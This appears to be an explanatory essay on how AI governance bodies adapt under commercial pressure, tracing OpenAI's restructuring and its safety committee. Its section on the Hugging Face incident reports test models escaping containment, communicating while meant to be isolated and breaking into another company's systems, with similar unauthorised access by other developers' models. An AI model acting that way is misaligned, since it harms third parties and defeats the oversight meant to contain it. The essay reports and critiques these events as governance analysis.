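# How AI governance bodies change under commercial pressure

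## How institutions change, and how commercial pressure reaches them

AI governance bodies are the organisations and committees that set, apply or check rules for artificial intelligence. Some are public, such as legislatures, regulators, and the institutes that several governments have founded to test advanced models. Others sit inside companies, such as a board of directors with a duty to weigh safety against profit, or a trust that can appoint some of the directors. A body's mandate is the work it is authorised and expected to do. Mandates, rules and working habits change after a body is founded, and the companies subject to them usually stand to gain or lose money from those changes.

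Institutional adaptation is a change in a body's rules, mandate or practice in response to experience or to its surroundings. It can make the body better or worse at its job. One cause is commercial pressure, which is influence from competition, investors, customers or lobbying, or from a body's own dependence on companies for money, staff or access. Elections, security scares and technical learning also lead bodies to rewrite their rules, often in the same months, and telling these causes apart is much of the difficulty in studying the subject.

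### Designing in advance and revising by trial

The classic account of trial and error in government is Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Lindblom imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. The official could list and rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings. The official would then list every possible policy, from strict central control to the removal of all public controls, and compare them systematically, guided by theory, to find the one that yields the most of what people value. Or the official could aim to keep prices level, let a few other goals complicate that aim, and ignore the rest for now.

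Lindblom called this more modest procedure the branch method, in contrast to the root method of working everything out from the beginning. Officials compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, choose one, and revisit it after seeing what happens. According to the summary in the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a good policy under the root method is the best means to an agreed end, while under the branch method it is one that people can agree on even if they disagree about what it is for. A senator worried about biological weapons and a senator worried about fraud could both vote to make companies test their models before release, without sharing a reason for it.

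Lindblom's case for muddling through rested partly on the limits of human reasoning and partly on competition among interests. Every important value would have some group as its watchdog, so one group would raise what another overlooked. *Assessing incrementalism*, a review of the theory half a century on, finds that later research supports the point about reasoning. It finds less support for the assumption that officials can undo a small step that turns out badly, because work on path dependence (the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt) suggests that they often can't. Lindblom also lost confidence in the watchdogs. *Politics and Markets* (1977) strongly criticized business influence, and by 1990 Lindblom was arguing that elites, mainly in business, gain from impaired thinking among ordinary citizens and encourage it. If some interests can afford far better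 watchdogs than others, trial and error will mostly correct the errors that hurt the better-funded interests.

*Foundations for the Future* (2021) argues that founders should think carefully about an institution's purpose, geography and capacity in advance, because institutions are hard to change once they exist and the ones governments create early will shape what governments can later do about AI. But the paper also acknowledges that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to forecast what governance AI will need, which is a strong argument for trial and error. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) accept both that early choices matter and that future needs are hard to predict. They warn that by the time anyone understands what a system can do, it may be too late to intervene, so they want early action by bodies that keep revising their approach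 as information arrives.

### Four kinds of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) that much institutional change is gradual. Other scholars have mostly explained change by shocks, such as wars or revolutions, that replace an old arrangement with a new one. The British House of Lords, for example, changed gradually from a chamber of aristocrats into a notable defender of civil liberties. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it but never did. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one eventually removed most of the hereditary members.

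Their explanation starts from the fact that nobody can write a rule precise enough to cover every case. Someone has to interpret and enforce it, and people who dislike the rule, or who see a use for it that its drafters did not, take advantage of that discretion to change how it is applied. Their explanation distinguishes four kinds of change.

- Layering means adding new rules or bodies on top of existing ones. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions, but could not stop them adding voluntary schemes alongside.
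- Drift means leaving a rule unchanged while circumstances change, so that its effect changes. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the cities as voters moved there.
- Conversion means turning an existing body or rule to a new purpose. In 1981 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions. Employers found enough ambiguity in them to promote company-level forms of representation that competed with the unions, and the unions came out weaker.
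- Displacement means removing existing rules and putting others in their place, overnight or bit by bit.

Any of these changes can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. When the US Congress created an equal employment commission in 1964, it kept the law weak more or less on purpose. Officials, civil rights groups and judges then interpreted the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

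According to Mahoney and Thelen, the kind of change that occurs depends on whether defenders of the existing rule can block change and on how much discretion the rule leaves to the people who interpret and enforce it. Defenders may be able to block change because they are powerful or because any change has to pass many points at which somebody can stop it.

| | Little discretion in applying the rule | Much discretion in applying the rule |
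|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

Suppose a country requires any company that trains a large AI model to submit the model to an outside laboratory, which tests whether it would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The company must wait sixty days before release while the laboratory runs its tests. In a strict version of this rule, the statute sets the model size, the list of tests and the sixty-day wait. In a loose version, the statute requires "adequate" testing of "highly capable" models, and an agency decides what those words cover.

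If a strict rule requires a sixty-day wait and its supporters in parliament can block repeal, companies that find the wait expensive can't remove it, and "sixty days" leaves no room for reinterpretation. But they can get a clause added, such as a fast track for any model that builds on one the laboratory has already tested. The original text stays in place, but if nearly every release uses the fast track within a few years, the sixty-day wait applies to almost nothing. This is layering, which Mahoney and Thelen associate with actors they call subversives, who follow the rules while hoping to replace them.

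If supporters of the loose version of the law have the same power to block changes, drift is the more likely result. The agency published its list of adequate tests in the year the law passed. Since then, models have improved and people have found new ways to misuse them, but updating the list would take staff, money and a quarrel nobody wants. Their veto doesn't help, because it can only block action and the problem is that nobody is updating the list. Drift also suits what Mahoney and Thelen call a parasitic symbiont, an actor that benefits from an institution while undermining its purpose. For example, a company that advertises its pass on the official test needs the test to survive but doesn't want it to get harder.

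Where the rule's supporters are weak, its opponents can be more direct. They replace the strict version outright, perhaps with a duty to publish a report on the company's own tests. They can leave the loose version in place and change how it is applied. For example, a new agency head might decide that "adequate" testing now means checking whether models are good enough for government contracts. The laboratory, its staff and the statute all remain, but the testing now supports sales. This is conversion, which Mahoney and Thelen link to opportunists, who have no settled view on whether the old rule should survive.

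The prediction is about what is likely, and it won't hold in every case. Drift, for example, needs little discretion. A statute that sets a fixed model size will cover more or fewer models each year as the technology changes, even if no official makes a decision, and the Japanese seats were also a case of exact boundaries becoming outdated. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), drawing on legal scholarship, notes that more exact rules limit discretion but also let people work out in advance how their compliance will be judged. A company that knows which tests its models will face can train them for those tests.

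### Long stillness and sudden jumps

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer a different account, called punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) attribute this pattern to limited attention. A government can concentrate on only a few issues at a time, so it leaves most of them to small communities of specialists. When a single interest dominates such a community, they call it a policy monopoly, and a favourable public image sustains it. Civilian nuclear power had such a monopoly for as long as people associated the technology with economic progress and expertise.

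While the monopoly lasts, it dampens pressure for change (negative feedback). When the image becomes negative, outsiders get involved, and each change makes further change more likely (positive feedback). Press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings about crime all rose together in the United States in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

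Much of the evidence comes from budgets. Researchers find that most yearly changes in government spending are tiny, few are moderate, and more are very large than a bell curve would predict, a pattern statisticians call high kurtosis. If governments adjusted spending in proportion to a steady flow of news, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports the same mix of many small changes and occasional very large ones in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary.

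Gradualists can fairly reply that pooling single years in this way ignores their order, and that many small steps can change a policy more than one jump. American housing assistance jumped from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975, but Medicare, the public health insurance programme, grew fairly steadily from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014.

In *How budgets change*, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) examined yearly changes in sequence across 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2014. Ignoring one-year blips, they found that almost 65% of the changes belonged to runs of four years or more in one direction, which supports the view that change is gradual. But changes within the long runs were just as jumpy as those outside them, and 21% of the growing runs accounted for 80% of the increase. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration gained major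 powers in 1938 and 1962, each time after a drug disaster. Between those years, the agency slowly built up the expertise and ideas that prepared the way for the second expansion.

A series of modest revisions to an AI rule would support the gradual view if each was roughly in proportion to what officials had just learned and together they produced a different regime. A rule that kept its wording while covering fewer and fewer models would also support it, though anyone who tracks only the text of laws would record this drift as stability. Evidence for the jumping view would be years of accumulating warnings with no change to the rule, then a rewrite soon after a scandal. Press coverage and hearings would have increased together before the rewrite, and the response would be out of proportion to the new facts. The kurtosis test is little use here because it needs several hundred observations,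 and a young body may have revised its rules only a handful of times.

### Five channels of commercial pressure

Commercial pressure can trigger sudden change in AI governance bodies or contribute to gradual drift. It reaches them by at least five routes, and through each it can speed up a revision, slow it down or alter its content.

Competition between firms is the most familiar source of commercial pressure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a firm that invests heavily in reducing risk may fall behind one that prioritizes speed, and companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A rival's launch gives a company's safety committee an immediate reason to shorten a review. Competition can also delay stricter rules, because no firm wants to adopt them first. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparison of OpenAI,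 Meta and Microsoft, traces Meta's governance problems to the priority it gave deployment in a competitive market, despite its responsible-AI structures. This looks like drift, though three case studies can't show how the companies would have behaved with fewer rivals.

In theory, competition may strengthen or weaken a company's safeguards, depending on where the company sits in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products based on it. The competing sellers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of the safety it supplies. The effect of competition presumably also depends on whether customers can recognise a safer product.

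A company that must raise money to survive has a further reason to hurry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI start-ups, despite their high valuations, are probably under pressure to survive as well as to win the race for market dominance, and that this combination pushes the care they take to prevent rare disasters further below the efficient level. An investor can press a board to bring a release forward, or to delay a costly safeguard until after the next funding round. But whoever bears the financial risk can also demand caution. The paper proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, with insurers enforcing minimum precautions.

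Companies put pressure on public bodies by lobbying. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* explains that an industry has far more at stake in a regulatory decision than the public does, so companies invest in influence while the scattered majority fails to organise against them. Lobbyists may ask officials to delay a costly rule that is about to take effect, or to speed up a favourable one under consideration. They can also change a rule's content by supplying draft amendments that busy officials have no time to write.

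Regulatory capture is the extreme case, in which an industry's own actions steer regulation towards its interest and away from the public's. This definition follows Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter places capture on a spectrum from weak to strong. Most claims of capture lack a rigorous causal test, according to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*.

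Commercial pressure can also work less visibly, through a governance body's dependence on companies. An institute that wants to test a model before release needs the company to provide it. A regulator that needs engineers may have to hire them from the firms it regulates, and may lose them to the same firms later. If it is funded by fees, it loses income when applicants go elsewhere. Kolt and colleagues describe a persistent information deficit in AI regulation, which companies are the obvious ones to fill. A body can revise its rules quickly and well when companies share what they know. Otherwise, it may put off any revision that would lose their goodwill, or end up examining only what they are happy to show. Mahoney and Thelen identify weak administrative capacity as an opening for drift and conversion, which are also the changes outsiders are least likely to notice because the text of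 the rule stays the same.

Countries also compete for investment and strategic position. A ministry that fears losing a data centre to a neighbour may rush to loosen a rule, or postpone a new one until the neighbour adopts it too. It may also keep an institution but change its purpose. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, one anonymous participant rated governance bodies as highly vulnerable to competitive dynamics and gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an example of an institute whose priorities and direction such dynamics can shift. That is one person's opinion. Competition between countries is also the channel in which commercial pressure is hardest to separate from national security as an explanation, because officials who worry about investment usually raise both concerns together.

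### Telling learning from weakening

A company or government that loosens a rule usually says it has learned something, and sometimes that is true. Four questions help determine whether it is: what evidence prompted the change, whether protection rose or fell, who decided, and whether anyone had stated the conditions for change beforehand.

Test results, audits and incident records that outsiders can inspect are evidence that an institution changed a rule because it learned something. A rival's launch or a funding deadline is only weak evidence against this, because good evidence can arrive in the same month as a rival's launch. Protection means the harm a rule actually prevents, which can differ from how strict the rule is on paper. A large company may welcome an expensive new requirement because smaller competitors can't afford it, and a rule tightened for that reason may protect only that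 company.

It matters who decides to loosen a rule, because people who profit from the change need more evidence to justify it than people who don't. Knowing who decided also helps identify causes other than commercial pressure. Mahoney and Thelen note that enforcement of American workplace safety law has varied wildly from one president to the next while the law stayed the same. When an agency changes course under a newly appointed head, an election may explain the change better than pressure from any company.

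The University of Utah's summary draws the practical lesson from Lindblom that a programme should set measures of its success and dates for review in advance. Few AI rules go that far. Kolt and colleagues looked at four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union, and found that all had some means of changing but none specified what information would lead to a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn to take a system off the high-risk list in its AI Act. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. That is fair, but without a stated condition, outsiders struggle to tell whether a regulator based its decision on evidence or looked for evidence after deciding.

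Lowering a requirement can pass all four questions. In the example of the sixty-day wait, the laboratory's records might show after two years that it finishes its tests within ten days and has never found anything later. Cutting the wait to twenty days would then lower the requirement without reducing protection. There would be little to object to if the statute had required a review of those records after two years and an agency with no stake in faster releases had carried it out. The same cut would be a weakening if it were made in the week after a foreign rival's release without anyone reading the records, even if by luck nobody was harmed.

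Kolt and colleagues give another reason why loosening a rule can be sound. Forceful intervention in a fast-spreading system may become harder to justify over time because it stops working. Closing borders, for example, does the most good before an epidemic has spread. Similarly, a rule that keeps a dangerous capability off the market may achieve little once anyone can download an equally capable model for free. Dropping the rule at that point could be sensible even if companies had lobbied against it from the start.

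## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A for-profit company now runs the business, but the nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors, and a committee of that board can stop the release of a model. OpenAI reached this arrangement by restructuring repeatedly over a decade, mostly when it needed more money than its existing structure could raise.

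### From donations to capped profits

The nonprofit had no shareholders. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it described a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But donations fell far short of the $1 billion in pledges the founders had announced. In 2024 OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, a co-founder, and more than $90 million from other donors. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year.

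In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and capped the profits investors could receive. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer.

This was layering, because the new layer altered the board's position without changing its powers. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge, its duty was still to the mission, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also had a good reason for the change, since it couldn't do its research without money for computers. But the directors of a charity now oversaw a business whose employees held stakes in it and whose largest investor supplied its computers.

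### The board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave few details. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation now looked doubtful. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had forced the dismissal left the board.

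The board had the legal authority to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, and no investor had a vote. It reinstated him because it couldn't run OpenAI without the staff, who could leave for jobs at Microsoft. Commercial pressure explains much of this, though the directors might have kept more of the staff's support if they had explained their decision better.

It is unclear whether the dispute over Altman's dismissal was about safety. Helen Toner, a director who left the board, later said that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information, including about safety processes. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The episode is therefore weak evidence that investors overruled a safety decision. It is much stronger evidence that a board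 can fail to remove a chief executive when employees and investors both object.

The new board added a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Less than two weeks earlier, Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of very advanced AI, had resigned and publicly complained that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. Altman was one of the committee's first members but left in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

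### The plan to end nonprofit control

That autumn OpenAI was also preparing to end the nonprofit's control of the business. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, reportedly on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In December it said that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would own some shares and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

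Mahoney and Thelen would call this displacement (see the previous section), which they expect where defenders of the old rule are too weak to block it. In OpenAI's case, two defenders could go to court, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired an independent financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities with assets in that state and ran a parallel investigation.

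In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials have an interest in claiming such victories, but OpenAI's announcement also cited its discussions with both offices, along with the views of civic leaders. Musk was suing to stop the conversion at the time, which may also have contributed to the decision.

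In May, OpenAI confirmed that it would still remove the caps on investors' profits, as the December plan would have done. Investors got conventional shares with no ceiling on their returns, and OpenAI continued to raise money with the nonprofit still in control. OpenAI did need capital, but that need was a stronger argument against the caps than against oversight by a charity. The need for capital also set the timetable, because a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, could reportedly have shrunk by half if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October.

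The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the conversion, compares the outcome with the earlier structure and the abandoned plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The comparison is roughly as follows.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
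| **Mission outranks profit** | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| **Nonprofit controls the business** | Yes, down to its management | No | Through safety approvals and the choice of directors |
| **Nonprofit gets profits above the cap** | Yes | No | No |
| **Nonprofit's own stake** | About 2% | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| **Attorneys general can oversee the business** | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new commitments |

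Some entries for the December plan are inferred from what the announcement left out, such as the caps. Otherwise, the comparison is a fair guide to the formal powers. On paper, protection ended up below its 2019 level but well above what OpenAI had proposed. The fall in practice may be smaller, given what happened when the old board used its full authority in 2023.

It is harder to say whether the public got a fair price. The nonprofit gave up a claim on all profits above the caps in exchange for its 26% stake and a warrant for more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the details of the caps it replaced.

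In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. OpenAI's funding history supports much of that conclusion. The reversal of May 2025 doesn't fit, since OpenAI gave up something it had said investors wanted. However, it took two state officials with legal power over the company to bring about the reversal, and the company's structure alone might not have been enough.

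### What the attorneys general secured

Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions, which are set out in the first 21 numbered paragraphs of the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware obtained largely the same terms. California also had economic concerns. The memorandum opens with praise for OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment is that both headquarters will stay in the state. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta lists that commitment beside the protection of charitable assets and the priority of safety. A state that wants to keep a large employer has a reason not to push it too hard, though nothing public indicates that Bonta traded any safety term for the headquarters.

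The most important commitment requires directors to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, without considering shareholders' financial interests. Suppose a new model has passed OpenAI's tests, but one director doubts the tests, and another month of checking would cost $500 million in sales. OpenAI's directors could not consider the lost sales, though the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh them against the doubts.

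Directors can still bring competition into the discussion. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity, so a director could argue in good faith that a month's delay would give the lead to a less careful rival and leave humanity worse off. An outsider would find it very hard to distinguish that argument from a convenient excuse.

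Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University told Fortune that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it. Fortune found that the nonprofit had dropped safety wording from the mission in its tax filings. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, describes this as part of the restructuring. But the California memorandum left the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, and it added safety to the company's certificate through the mission-only rule. A bigger gap is that OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". On other decisions, such as those about lobbying, directors may balance mission and profit as they see fit.

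The nonprofit's board also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings, the nonprofit has 26% of them, so removing a director it wanted to keep would take about 90% of the remaining votes. That would be difficult, but the percentage needed falls whenever OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's portion shrinks.

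The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings. The committee oversees safety practices in model development and deployment, and a contract gives it the right to approve the company's actions in this area. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The details are in that contract and a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI has published.

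The attorneys general arranged to keep monitoring OpenAI. Senior company officials must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a weakening of its own rights. Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone.

Not For Private Gain reads one of the terms generously, saying that the company must adopt the OpenAI Charter. The Charter is a 2018 set of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. California's text requires the company to "publish" the Charter, and adds that the Charter describes the principles the company will use. Delaware's summary is a little stronger, saying that the company will use those principles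 to carry out the mission. The campaign itself accepts that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

### How the committee has worked

Most of what outsiders know about the committee's work comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter testified in the case in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript in a review of OpenAI's compliance. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Many other times, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the release. He said nobody had pushed back.

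This sworn testimony comes from the person best placed to know, and it counts against the idea that the committee is only for show. But nobody has published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because its requests were easy to grant. A three-day delay would be much weaker evidence of respect than a three-month delay while OpenAI was racing Google.

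Critics doubt that the committee can do its job with the people it has. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The California agreement does not require the Foundation to staff the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* claims that it does. The agreement requires the company to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee is short of staff, the nonprofit's board may not have asked for any.

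The nonprofit's board has reasons not to be demanding. When the restructuring took effect, every member except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two more directors to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain notes that both run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. The campaign calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise of a majority of independent directors, but that overstates the case. Altman is the only director who works for the company, and the agreement is weak enough to let the company's board judge whether any other tie compromises a director.

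The nonprofit also gains financially when the company grows. Not For Private Gain put the value of the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. The campaign worries that the warrant, which pays only if the share price rises tenfold in time, could bias the committee towards speed. That incentive remains even though the mission-only rule forbids committee members from acting on it.

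OpenAI's announcement of the restructuring, *Built to benefit everyone*, calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This is a reasonable account of who does the research, but as an account of the nonprofit's purpose it resembles the December 2024 plan, in which the nonprofit would have given money away without overseeing the company. If directors come to think of the nonprofit this way, they could turn it into a grantmaker without changing the agreements.

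The OpenAI Foundation says in a hiring notice that it has "much of the organization still left to build". Slow recruitment at a young organisation is a more innocent explanation for thin staffing than reluctance to oversee the company, but a committee that reviews every major model can't wait long for staff.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

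Not For Private Gain's review, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, describes several missed warnings. In May a team noticed that AI agents were communicating when they should have been isolated from one another, but did not understand what this meant. In late June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server in early July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days. The company has acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests. It has called the incident a potential "warning shot" for loss of control.

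All of this happened before release. The committee is best known for its power over releases, but its mandate also covers development, so it had the formal authority to demand safer testing if it knew about the problem. The California memorandum entitles the committee's chair to whatever safety information reaches the company's board. It does not require anyone to report an incident directly to the committee, though the unpublished documents might. If engineers don't recognise a warning, they won't pass it to their managers, and neither board will hear of it. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier problems.

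This is partly drift. The attorneys general took over powers that the board had defined in 2024, when releasing a model seemed to pose the greatest danger. By mid-2026 a model could attack another company while still in testing, and halting its release would have come too late to prevent that.

Not For Private Gain argues that the incident calls into question whether OpenAI follows the mission-only rule. Showing that it does not would require evidence of motive, and none is public. Staff may have resumed testing in July because of commercial deadlines, or they may have misjudged the risk. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after their developers accidentally left them in environments without proper isolation. This suggests an industry-wide problem, which could come from competitive pressure or from ignorance of what the models could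 do.

In response, OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation, slowed some training, and promised new safeguards and an update to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. On 26 August it published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

Two days later OpenAI restarted its largest training run, and around the beginning of September it released Astra, a model it had classed as having critical cyber capabilities. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view. Without the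 committee's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the new safeguards justified the release or the committee gave way to a company in a hurry.

### Developments since September 2026

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and is one of the more prominent researchers warning about catastrophic risk. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

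The agreements required a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and the deadline was seven weeks away. California's text refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which a strict reader might take to exclude a newcomer. Delaware asked only for two directors who do not serve on the company's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which calls the timing a public relations move, accepts that the appointment meets the requirement. OpenAI had to appoint or reassign somebody by late October in any case, so the incident probably influenced the choice of person more than the decision to fill the seat.

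Christiano's appointment to the board was uncomfortable for OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these were rough personal estimates, and asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Because of the appointment, Christiano, who is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for testing advanced models, will now withdraw from all model evaluations there.

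By that standard, the company's first public report on its mission matters a great deal. The California agreement requires a report at least once a year, and the first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October 2026. OpenAI had published none by September and appears to have published none by early December. Publishing late would be a small breach, but the report is the obvious place for OpenAI to explain what the committee did before and after the Hugging Face incident. It may still leave that out, because the company's board decides what goes into it (Ebrahim, 2026).

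Other sources of information have since opened up. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR and three other outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If their findings go to the committee, its members will no longer depend entirely on managers to learn what is going wrong. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents.

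OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him on the work still to do on "safety and alignment" and with governments.

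Safety may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to delay its IPO, but the company had financial reasons to wait even before Altman mentioned safety, so the delay is not clear evidence that it put safety ahead of money. In late June, before the public knew of the Hugging Face incident, Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a delay because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Investors have since become harder to persuade. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI hoped in September to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and it expected to list in the first half of 2027.

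A stock market listing would dilute the nonprofit's 26% stake if the company issued new shares. If the stake fell to 20%, holders of about 83% of the other shares could remove a director, compared with 90% now. The nonprofit would keep its special class of shares, which carries the power to appoint directors, unless somebody changed the terms. The company can't weaken those shares without the nonprofit's written approval, and the attorneys general would get 21 days' notice, though the agreement gives them no explicit veto. The nonprofit's board could also choose to give up the shares, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board.

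## Company safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one, and Williams and Freund counted nine other companies that did by early 2026 (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but managers write the company's framework.

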